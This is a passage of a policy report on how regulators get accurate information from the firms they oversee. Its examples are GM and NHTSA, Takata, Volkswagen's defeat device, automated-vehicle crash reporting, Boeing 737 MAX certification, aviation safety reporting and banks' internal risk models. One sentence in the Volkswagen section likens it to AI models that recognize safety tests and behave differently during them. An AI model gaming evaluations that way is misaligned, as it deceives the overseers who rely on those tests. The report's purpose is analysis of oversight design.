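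GM's writing habits made that harder. The company trained engineers to avoid words such as "dangerous" and "defect" when describing problems in writing. Some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want a written record. The tobacco companies avoided putting damaging research in writing so that plaintiffs would not find it, but GM's caution also kept the company itself from seeing the problem.

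### Why NHTSA missed the defect

Between 2003 and 2013, GM sent NHTSA about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the models it later recalled. Drivers sent 9,266 complaints. Most of these probably concerned other faults, but several described the defect precisely. GM and NHTSA's contractors filed them under different headings.

| Date | What the document described | Category |
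|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | A driver's knee hit the keys and shut off a Saturn Ion's engine | "Unknown or Other" and headlight switch |
| March 2005 | A GM employee's knee hit the key holder and a Cobalt stalled on a highway | Engine and engine cooling |
| February 2007 | A GM bulletin warned of keys turning by accident and electrical systems failing | Steering |
| May 2007 | A GM employee's knee repeatedly turned off a Pontiac Solstice | Electrical |
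| June 2007 | A state trooper linked a Cobalt's ignition switch to air bags that did not inflate in a fatal crash | None of the listed systems |

The Wisconsin trooper had solved the problem by examining one wrecked car and searching NHTSA's own website. The car's ignition was in the "accessory" position, and the site had five complaints of Cobalts turning off while moving. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the trooper's report in 2007, but neither noted the link. NHTSA's crash investigators suggested the same explanation that April, but the defects office said its staff did not review their report.

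In September 2007, a NHTSA screener proposed an investigation into air bag failures in the Cobalt and the Ion, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. A panel rejected the proposal in November. According to staff, its members thought the air bags had not inflated because the drivers were not wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. They did not understand when these air bags were supposed to inflate. NHTSA's head of enforcement wanted more information quickly, so the screener was supposed to keep monitoring the problem. The screener left in 2008, and nobody took over.

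The panel's one respectable argument relied on complaints, which are a poor measure of a defect that kills people because those killed cannot file them. An air bag investigator had calculated that drivers complained about air bags in these cars no more often than in similar ones. But when NHTSA compared 22 models in 2011, the Cobalt ranked 15th for complaints about air bags, fourth for deaths and second for injuries.

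In 2012 GM switched to a newer Microsoft Word format for its reports, which NHTSA's text filter could not read. Of 13 later air bag reports that may have involved GM's faulty ignition switch, NHTSA staff read one before the recall. They did not notice that the filter could not read the new format until after the recall.

The inspector general blamed a lack of training and supervision. Three screeners who handled air bags had no training in them, and one of the three had been hired to work on child seats and had no engineering or automotive background. The employees who interpreted the statistical tests had no training in statistics. NHTSA accepted all 17 of the inspector general's recommendations. It pointed out that it had eight screeners, four early-warning analysts and 16 investigators for 265 million vehicles, or one employee for every 9.5 million. Even so, its investigations over the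 previous decade had led to 1,889 recalls.

The inspector general did not examine whether GM had disclosed everything it knew, so the audit does not clear the company. GM began the recall in February 2014. Its compensation fund had approved 114 death claims by June 2015, and The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* gives a later count of at least 124 deaths. GM forfeited $900 million to the US government.

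### Takata's altered test results

Takata, a Japanese company that supplied air bags to many carmakers, hid test failures that better training at NHTSA would not have exposed. Its inflators used ammonium nitrate, an explosive chemical, to fill the bag, and some burst. According to the Justice Department's *Takata Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $1 Billion*, the company knew from about 2000 that some inflators did not meet carmakers' specifications and that some had ruptured in tests. It gave the carmakers false reports that made the inflators look better and sometimes left out the ruptures. Executives discussed the falsification by email and kept withholding the real data after inflators had begun to injure and kill people.

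The carmakers also knew less than Takata about the inflators. A carmaker that believed Takata's figures would have passed the error on to NHTSA in good faith. The early-warning system could reveal the danger only after the inflators were on the road and had injured people.

By January 2017, authorities had linked the ruptures to at least 16 deaths worldwide, according to Fortune (2017). That month, Takata agreed to plead guilty to wire fraud and pay $1 billion. The total included $850 million for carmakers' recall costs, $125 million for injured people and a $25 million fine.

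### How a small study exposed Volkswagen

Volkswagen's official test results were real measurements, but they did not show how its diesel cars behaved on the road. Regulators tested the cars in a laboratory on treadmill-like rollers. Software in the cars recognized the test and turned on the full pollution controls, then turned them off in ordinary driving. Dan Carder, who led the West Virginia University research center that exposed the problem, compared the official procedure to giving a student the questions before an exam.

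The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean. It expected the cars sold under strict American rules to prove this, so the center was not looking for fraud. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) reports that the university proposed a budget of about $193,662 and received $69,387.

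In spring 2013 the team tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 by driving them with portable instruments on board over five routes covering California cities, highways and hills. They also tested the two Volkswagens in the state regulator's laboratory and used the Passat to check that the portable instruments agreed with the laboratory's.

In the laboratory, the Volkswagens emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer, well below the limit of about 0.044. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reported that on the road, one of them emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The comparison ruled out the possibility that the cars were always dirty, but it did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated. The team published its report in May 2014. Regulators then did their own investigation,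 and in September 2015 Volkswagen engineers admitted using the software.

Luck played a large part. The researchers had meant to test near home and in Florida but could not find suitable diesel cars. Regulators had a warning from the 1990s, when truck engine makers used software that behaved differently in the laboratory than on the road. WVU Magazine's *Double Exposure* (2016) reports that the $1 billion settlement in that case led to portable measuring equipment, which the university helped develop. But regulators kept testing diesel passenger cars only in the laboratory.

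In January 2017 the Justice Department announced that Volkswagen had agreed to plead guilty and pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of a $15 billion settlement in 2016. The 2017 penalties alone came to about $62,000 for every dollar of the university's grant. That ratio overstates the return on road testing, because most such studies would find nothing. But if only one study in a thousand exposed a fraud of this size, the thousand would cost about $69 million, less than 2% of the 2017 penalties. The researchers gained little from their discovery, and in 2016 Carder was still losing sleep over how to pay his staff (Ewing 2016, *Researchers Who Exposed VW Gain Little Reward From Success*).

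### Matching the remedy to the failure

A demand for more data would help with only some of these failures.

| What went wrong | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The company did not send the evidence | A carmaker omitted 1,700 death and injury claims | Inspecting the company's records and comparing its reports with lawsuits and complaints |
| Officials had the evidence and did not understand it | GM's ignition switch | Trained staff, and someone responsible for connecting reports about different parts |
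| The company falsified the results | Takata's inflator tests | Independent tests of parts taken from production |
| The product behaved differently during the test | Volkswagen's diesel cars | Tests in ordinary use that the company cannot predict |

More reports could have made the Cobalt defect harder to spot, since NHTSA's staff already set most complaints aside. Letting outsiders read the data might help more, as the trooper's search suggests. But NHTSA treats field reports as confidential, although its staff consider them the most valuable early-warning data. Carmakers could reasonably argue that employees would write less frankly if competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers could read every report.

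The remedy for Takata would not have worked against Volkswagen, because an independent laboratory that repeated the official emissions test would have gotten the same clean result. AI models that recognize safety tests pose a similar problem for regulators, even when no engineer designed them to cheat.

### Crash reports from automated cars

The early-warning system is too slow and too general for automated driving. Its reports arrive quarterly, cover a death only if somebody has made a claim or alleged a defect, and do not identify cars with automated systems. In 2021 NHTSA therefore ordered companies to report crashes directly, both for cars that drive themselves and for driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a human stays alert.

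NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* sets out the current version of the crash-reporting rules, in force since June 2025. Companies have five days to report a crash if the system was on within the previous 30 seconds and the crash killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, involved hitting a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or set off an air bag. For self-driving cars, companies must also report crashes that require a tow truck, and some minor crashes monthly.

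Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA extended the deadline because its staff often did not follow up for several days, and most companies contacted the agency at once about notable crashes anyway. The agency expects the industry to spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the revised order, roughly the work of ten full-time employees. Consumer Reports objects in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that many crashes involving driver assistance no longer have to be reported, even when the car needs towing.

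The revision also ended the requirement that companies with no crashes to report confirm this every month. Now a company that has had no crashes looks the same as one that has failed to report them, which is the ambiguity Dye described in firms that stay silent.

A prompt report can still be false. On October 2, 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise hit a woman in San Francisco after another vehicle had thrown her into its path. The car stopped, then dragged her more than 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's written report to NHTSA the next day left out the dragging. According to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, employees had tried to show officials a video that morning, but the part showing the dragging did not play. Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the video the same day, so the agency had footage of the dragging,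 but the company did not correct its report. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

In September 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla for reporting numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Investigates Tesla Over Delayed Crash Reporting*. The public sees even less than NHTSA does, because parts of the filings are redacted. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found the three crashes in NHTSA filings, but the redactions limited what outsiders could learn about them. The missing details matter because a system being on does not show that it caused a crash.

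In 2026 NHTSA asked to keep the order for another three years. The Trump administration is also developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Neither step solves a problem that Senator Markey's office raised with NHTSA, which is that Tesla receives no data from a crash violent enough to destroy the car's communications. The reporting deadline starts only when the company learns of the crash, so NHTSA may have to learn about some of the worst crashes from the police first.

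## Aviation: certification by the manufacturer and protected reporting

US carmakers certify their own cars, and NHTSA looks for defects once the cars are on the road. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), by contrast, must approve an aircraft's design before the manufacturer can sell the aircraft, but the manufacturer's own employees do most of the checking on the FAA's behalf.

### How manufacturers' employees certify aircraft

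Under a program the FAA created in 2005, a manufacturer runs a unit of authorized representatives who stay on its payroll but act for the FAA when they decide whether part of a design meets FAA rules. The FAA is supposed to decide on new or safety-critical features itself, check the representatives' work and issue the final certificate.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives two reasons for delegating: the FAA has a limited staff, and the manufacturer's engineers know the product. On many projects, representatives do more than 90% of the certification work. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities point out that most countries delegate too, and argue that even extensive delegation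 can be safe if the regulator stays closely involved. Defenders of delegation can also cite US airlines' record of one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, though pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers share the credit.

The FAA had difficulty staying closely involved at Boeing. Its office overseeing the company had 45 employees, including 24 engineers. Boeing had about 1,500 representatives, more than 60 for each FAA engineer. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91.

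### How MCAS became more powerful

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. In one required test, a tight turn at high speed, the control column did not resist the pilot as smoothly as required. Boeing fixed this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down even when the plane was flying normally.

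Airline pilots rarely fly such turns. But flight tests also found unacceptable handling at low speed as the plane approached a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the maximum stabilizer movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The head of the technical review wrote that MCAS had evolved "from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

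Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. It relied on pilots to notice a fault and correct it quickly. To show that the plane stayed controllable after an unwanted stabilizer movement, Boeing assumed the stabilizer moved at 0.2 degrees per second for three seconds. MCAS moved it at 0.27 degrees per second, so a slow pilot reaction mattered much more.

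| Time before the pilot reacts | Speed of movement | Total movement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds, as in the certification test | 0.2 degrees per second | 0.6 degrees |
| 3 seconds | 0.27 degrees per second | 0.8 degrees |
| 4 seconds | 0.27 degrees per second | 1.1 degrees |
| 10 seconds | 0.27 degrees per second | 2.5 degrees, the limit for one activation |

Boeing had evidence that a ten-second response time was realistic, because in November 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response time of four seconds. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the assumption of a three-second reaction goes back decades, to a time when crews watched the autopilot constantly. The review cites a NASA study in which airline pilots took much longer to respond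 than the guidance allows, even when they expected the problem.

The review also questioned how Boeing calculated the risk of MCAS failure. Boeing classed one kind of failure as "hazardous", so it had to show that the chance of that failure was no more than one in ten million per flight hour. It multiplied the chance that the system would fail by one in a thousand, the chance that the plane would be flying in certain unusual conditions. As a result, a system that failed once in 10,000 hours would meet the requirement. The review called this calculation a nonstandard use of the guidance.

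On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered the MCAS software on Lion Air flight 610 minutes after takeoff from Jakarta. The software pushed the plane's nose down more than 20 times as the pilots fought it, and all 189 people on board died. The same failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on March 10, 2019, killing 157. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX, for 20 months according to NBC San Diego.

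### Who knew about the danger

The FAA at first planned to review MCAS but late in the process handed final approval to Boeing, according to Insurance Journal (2020). FAA certification engineers examined the system in detail only after the Lion Air crash, when some of them first saw how it worked as a whole.

The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reports an inspector general's finding that the FAA's flight-test staff knew Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. Within hours of approving the change, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed thought MCAS still worked as originally designed, according to The Columbian.

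| Evidence | Who had it before the first crash | Who lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| A test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond | Boeing engineers and at least four authorized representatives | Boeing's chief project engineer when he approved the 2016 change; investigators found no sign that the FAA or airlines knew |
| MCAS became more powerful in 2016 | Boeing's program managers and FAA flight-test staff | FAA certification engineers and training officials |
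| MCAS relied on one sensor | Boeing engineers, including a representative who questioned it in 2015 | The chief project engineer when he approved the change; the certification documents did not make it clear to FAA engineers |
| An alert that the plane's two sensors disagreed did not work on most planes | Boeing from August 2017, including one representative | The FAA, airlines and pilots |

### Concealment, confusion and dependence

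The broken alert is the clearest case of deliberate concealment. The alert was part of the FAA-approved design, but it was inoperative on more than 80% of the planes. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and planned to fix the software in 2020. By the time of the Lion Air crash, the company had delivered about 200 planes with the fault. DeFazio and Larsen, who led the House investigation, later asked the inspector general to examine why the FAA had not acted against Boeing.

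Boeing also had a financial reason to make MCAS look minor. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots switching from the older 737. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and held options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and $391 million. In 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed to the plan.

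Boeing replied that it had told the FAA about MCAS by name many times and had called it new. The House committee accepted that Boeing did not hide MCAS from regulators, but found that the company concealed the system's existence from pilots. The ten-second test is a harder case, because the FAA lacked this result, which mattered most, but the rules did not require Boeing to share it.

Much of the remaining failure came from confusion inside the company. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the more powerful MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor, could activate repeatedly, or had performed badly in the simulator. After a test flight in June 2016, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, though he added that a pilot could end up fighting the software. A duty to report known dangers might not have brought the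 problem to the FAA, because the people who understood parts of it had not combined what they knew.

The FAA relies on manufacturers to identify significant changes to older aircraft models, and Boeing did not flag the MCAS software, according to The Columbian's report on a 2021 audit. The audit, by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process but that the FAA had still seriously misunderstood the software.

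Authorized representatives could have corrected this, but they had reasons not to. Boeing's procedures required them to try to resolve any concern inside the company first. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that Boeing had captured the FAA. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but the inspector general and the international experts also found poor communication and too little independence. The best evidence of capture comes from other disputes, in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favor on lightning protection for the 787 and a rudder cable on the 737 MAX. Those specialists had not adopted Boeing's view, so this looks more like managers yielding to pressure than capture through expertise.

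Capture through expertise also explains little about MCAS, because FAA engineers could hardly have adopted Boeing's view of a system they had never fully seen. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that Boeing would probably have made the design safer if FAA engineers had been involved, which suggests that the agency still had independent judgment. The theory better fits the assumption about pilots' reactions, since both the FAA and Boeing relied on that assumption for years without a clear basis. Even after the crashes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots would respond to an MCAS failure.

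### The 2020 law and the criminal case

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about their airliners, including the workings and possible failures of any system that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each new authorized representative, and the law forbids managers to interfere with them. The FAA must also review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates certain critical decisions.

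Congress kept the delegation system, and representatives still depend on Boeing for their pay. An expert panel created by the law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and layoffs.

The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States. The company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA training officials about MCAS and agreed to pay $2.5 billion to defer prosecution. Only $243.6 million of that was a criminal fine, while $1.77 billion went to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families.

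Prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot. In November 2016 he had found in a simulator that MCAS also worked at low speed, and he told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Two months later he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from a document on pilot training. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

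In 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate program to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal. In 2025 the department agreed to drop the charge if Boeing paid or invested another $1.1 billion, including about $445 million for the families. O'Connor dismissed the case that November, although he wrote that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed to protect passengers. The families asked an appeals court to overturn the dismissal.

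### Why pilots report their mistakes to NASA

To learn of mistakes and near misses, US aviation relies instead on voluntary reports from individuals to an agency that cannot punish them. On December 1, 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, and their airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

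The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports, and the FAA continued to pay for the program. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has now received more than two million reports and receives roughly 100,000 a year.

Anyone involved in aviation can send a report, including pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may call the reporter for details. If a hazard looks urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever can fix it. NASA then removes identifying details, sends the reporter a dated receipt, and adds some reports to a public database.

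The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern an accident or a crime. NASA passes reports about accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. The FAA can still learn of a violation from another source, such as radar, and record it. But it will not fine the reporter or suspend the license if four conditions hold:

- The violation was not deliberate.
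- It involved no crime or accident and did not show that the person was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

The FAA gives up little by offering this protection, because it would otherwise never have heard about many of the mistakes. The protection covers only individuals, and penalty relief for companies that report themselves works differently.

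### Programs run by airlines

NASA cannot order an airline to change its training, and once it has removed the identifying details from a report, nobody can ask the crew further questions. Many airlines therefore run an Aviation Safety Action Program under an agreement with the FAA and usually a union. Employees report to a committee with one member from each party. The committee normally decides by consensus how to respond, and might send a pilot for extra training or ask the airline to rewrite a confusing checklist. If the committee accepts a report, the FAA does not seek a penalty. The committee rejects reports that involve crimes, drugs or alcohol, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety.

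Unlike NASA's system, these programs let the FAA help examine the event. They depend on employees trusting both the agency and their employer, and a program can collapse if the union thinks the airline has used reports to discipline people.

Airlines also collect data from flight recorders to find problems that nobody reported, such as planes that regularly approach a runway too fast. The FAA has agreed not to use this data to punish anyone except for crimes or deliberate wrongdoing. Because the recorders cover routine flights, airlines can calculate how often a problem occurs, which they cannot do from voluntary reports.

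### What voluntary reports leave out

A rise in reports may mean that flying has become riskier or that people have become more willing to report. For the same reason, a safer airline can look more dangerous. If its pilots make 300 errors and report half of them, it produces 150 reports, while an airline whose pilots make 1,000 errors and report 10% produces only 100. Several people can also report the same event, and NASA does not verify most accounts.

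The protection affects which errors people report. Suppose a suspension would cost a pilot $20,000. If a controller saw the pilot fly at the wrong altitude and there is a 50% chance of suspension, the protection is worth $10,000. If the pilot misread a checklist and nobody noticed, the chance might be 1% and the protection worth $200. Many pilots report unnoticed errors anyway to warn others, but the database probably overrepresents errors that somebody else could see.

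People can report only what they notice and understand. Before the Lion Air crash, most pilots did not know that MCAS existed, so they could not have reported that it relied on one sensor. In November 2018, after Boeing had told airlines about the software, an American captain complained to NASA that the flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". Newspapers found the complaint in the public database the following March, after the second crash.

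Boeing's engineers knew more than the pilots, but protected reporting offered them almost nothing. An engineer worried about the sensor had no pilot's license to lose, but might have feared losing his job. Engineers at AI developers are in a similar position because they need no government license to do their work.

A 2024 FAA rule requires the companies that design and build aircraft to run confidential reporting systems for their employees. Those reports go to the company, which sends the FAA a summary every six months.

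## Banks: capital rules based on banks' own risk models

Boeing's employees judge whether a design meets rules that the FAA has written. Large banks have even more influence over their own regulation, because their estimates of risk help determine how much capital they must hold.

### How a bank's estimate sets its own requirement

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have put in or left in the business, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Banks tend to hold less capital than society would like, because deposit insurance and bailouts shift some of their losses to the public (a form of moral hazard) and because the same profit on less capital gives shareholders a higher return.

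The Basel Committee, whose members are central banks and supervisors from 27 jurisdictions, agrees on minimum standards that each member writes into its own rules. Under the first accord, in 1988, a corporate loan had a risk weight of 100%, no matter how creditworthy the borrower was. The capital requirement was 8%, so a bank needed $8 million of capital for every $100 million it lent to companies.

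The second accord, Basel II, let banks replace the fixed weight with one calculated from their own estimates, most importantly the probability that the borrower will default within a year. The supervisor must approve each model, and the bank must first show that it has used the model internally for at least three years. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) reports that many banks have more than 100 such models, with thousands of parameters.

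*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) gives an example of how much a bank can gain from a lower risk estimate on a typical corporate loan.

| Estimated default rate | Risk weight | Capital needed for a $100 million loan |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 90% | $7.2 million |
| 0.8% | 75% | $6.0 million |

Nearly halving its estimate frees $1.2 million of the bank's capital, a sixth of the original requirement. If the loan earns $1 million a year, the return on shareholders' money rises from 13.9% to 16.7%. The error is hard to spot because, across 100 such loans, the two estimates differ by less than one default a year.

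### German loans under two rules

Behn and colleagues tested whether banks take advantage of this. Of the 1,603 German banks in their sample, 45 applied to use their own models after 2007. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank had some loans under its own model and others under the standard rule. The bank estimated default rates for both groups, but only the estimates for the first group affected how much capital it had to hold.

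From 2008 to 2012, the banks' estimates of the yearly default rate averaged 2.6% for loans under the standard rule, and between 1.9% and 2.6% of those loans defaulted each year. For loans whose capital requirements were based on these estimates, the estimates averaged 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of the loans defaulted each year.

The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrowers. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at firms that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, with one loan under an approved model and the other still under the standard rule. Both banks estimated the same firm's chance of default, and the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower.

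The gap was widest for the borrowers that banks rated safest, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital.

| Bank's estimate of the default rate | Capital required per €100 of unsecured lending, using the estimates | Using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | €13.50 | €14.30 |

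By this rough calculation, using actual default rates would have raised the banks' capital requirement for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The safest-rated borrowers account for €24.4 billion of that increase.

The models could look too optimistic even if every bank was honest, because a bank whose model is too optimistic about a firm will offer it the cheapest loan and win its business. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, but banks charged more on loans under their own models (8.8% on average, against 7.9% on other loans), even to the same firm in the same year. This suggests that the banks knew about the extra risk, but supervisors did not see the interest rates.

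When an existing loan moved to the new system, the bank's estimate did not change significantly. But by 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. Bankers may have stopped entering unfavorable impressions, such as doubts about a firm's managers, once the models helped determine how much capital the bank needed.

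### Trading losses and the penalty for bad forecasts

Banks also use their own models to set capital for trading. A bank forecasts its "value at risk", the daily loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. The capital requirement is a multiple of the ten-day version of this figure. Supervisors count the days in a year when losses exceed the forecast. The multiple is three if there are four or fewer such days, and it rises to four if there are ten or more.

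Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, used the breaches to separate false reporting from risk-taking. A bank that makes bigger bets should forecast bigger losses, but its losses should still exceed the forecast on only one day in 100. They collected 497 quarterly observations from 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. An accurate model would produce about 0.63 breaches a quarter. The average was 0.54 over the whole period, but 0.09 in 2002–2006 and 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007–2009.

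After a bank's equity ratio fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches the next quarter. The comparison controls for each bank's usual record and for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. It does not rule out that some banks were badly prepared for the crisis and so lost capital just as their models failed.

Begley and colleagues found that banks just above the penalty threshold of five breaches had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. A bank above the threshold already faces much of the extra scrutiny that breaches bring, so it has less to lose from another one. A bank with a poor model would also be more likely to cross the threshold and keep having breaches, but it is hard to see why model quality would drop sharply between four breaches and five.

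The penalty is also imprecise. The table below is based on the assumptions of normally distributed daily trading results and 250 trading days a year.

| Bank's forecast | Expected breaches a year | Chance of a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2.5 | 11% |
| 10% too low | 4.5 | 48% |
| 20% too low | 7.8 | 89% |

A bank that understates its risk by 10% escapes a penalty about half the time, while about one honest bank in nine is penalized. The penalty also comes late, which weakens it further. A bank short of capital, the kind supervisors most need accurate figures from, can hold less now and be penalized later, when raising money may be easier.

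### Comparing banks that lend to the same borrower

Supervisors can detect some bias without waiting for losses. Since 2009, US supervisors have collected large banks' risk estimates for syndicated loans, in which several banks lend jointly to one borrower, partly to compare the banks' estimates.

Plosser and Santos used this data to study 15 banks, which they could not name, and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. They compared each bank's estimate of the default rate with the median estimate for the same loan. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. A bank whose ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets was one percentage point lower tended to give estimates about 0.07 percentage points lower.

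The pattern also appeared within the same bank as its capital changed, which is evidence against the explanation that cautious and bold banks simply see risk differently. It was stronger for private companies, where banks have more room for judgment. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained the interest rates on their loans less well, a result that Plosser and Santos kept in the published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018).

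The two studies of lending differ on where the bias is greatest. Behn and colleagues found it among the safest borrowers, where a small cut in the risk estimate saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos found that scarce capital mattered more for risky borrowers, where a bank needs a bigger cut to save the same amount. The results may be compatible, since one study measured gaps mainly in proportional terms and the other in percentage points. But both teams interpreted their own pattern as a sign that banks were trying to save capital, so neither pattern is much evidence of motive. The link between scarce capital and low estimates is better evidence, because it appears in all three studies.

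Comparing banks' estimates can't show which bank is right. If every bank understates a borrower's risk by 20%, the median is 20% too low and no bank stands out. Plosser and Santos also warn that banks that expect to be compared may report what they think the others will report. The German study avoids both problems because it checks the estimates against actual defaults.

### What the models know

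The case for internal models starts with two flaws in the fixed rule. If every corporate loan needs the same capital, a bank earns more by lending to riskier firms, which pay higher interest. Banks also know a great deal about their borrowers' accounts, managers and competitors, and a flat 100% risk weight uses none of this knowledge.

The German data partly supports this defense. In the table of German loans, the capital that actual defaults would have required rises with each step up in the banks' risk estimates, so the models ranked the four groups correctly even though they underestimated the risk. After the reform, banks with their own models increased lending by about 9% relative to other banks, especially to borrowers they rated as safe, which was the accord's aim. Small banks could not afford the models, so the capital savings went to their largest competitors.

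Banks also disagree for honest reasons. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, traces differences in estimates for the same borrower to banks' models and private information as well as to their incentives. A supervisor who forced every bank to use the median estimate would lose some of that information.

A supervisor could try to keep a bank's ranking of borrowers by risk but correct the level of its estimates, doubling them if twice as many borrowers default as the bank predicted. However, a bank that expected this could lower its next estimates further. Behn and colleagues doubt that models written by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would adapt to those too. They think simpler rules might work better, but they did not weigh the lost capital against the benefits of extra lending.

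### The floor under banks' estimates

Basel III, the current accord, still lets banks use their own models but limits how much they can gain from them. It sets a minimum for some inputs, including the estimated default rate. It also has an "output floor", which stops a bank's modeled requirement from falling below 72.5% of the standard rule's requirement. If the standard rule requires $100 million and the bank's models produce a figure of $55 million, the bank must hold $72.5 million, and lowering its estimates further would not reduce that amount.

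The floor applies even without evidence that a bank has misreported, so it also raises capital requirements for banks whose loans are safe. Once a bank reaches the floor, it again has an incentive to choose riskier borrowers. Risk.net's *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* reported a forecast that the floor would determine the requirements of almost a quarter of banks by 2028, up from 6% at the end of 2021.

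According to the Basel Committee, the floor was in effect in around 80% of member jurisdictions by the end of September 2025. These include the European Union, where the floor is still rising toward its final level.

The United States had no final rule at the start of December 2026. In March, its banking agencies replaced a 2023 proposal with a new one (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). The new proposal gave no date for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). On December 1, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

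### When the disaster is rare

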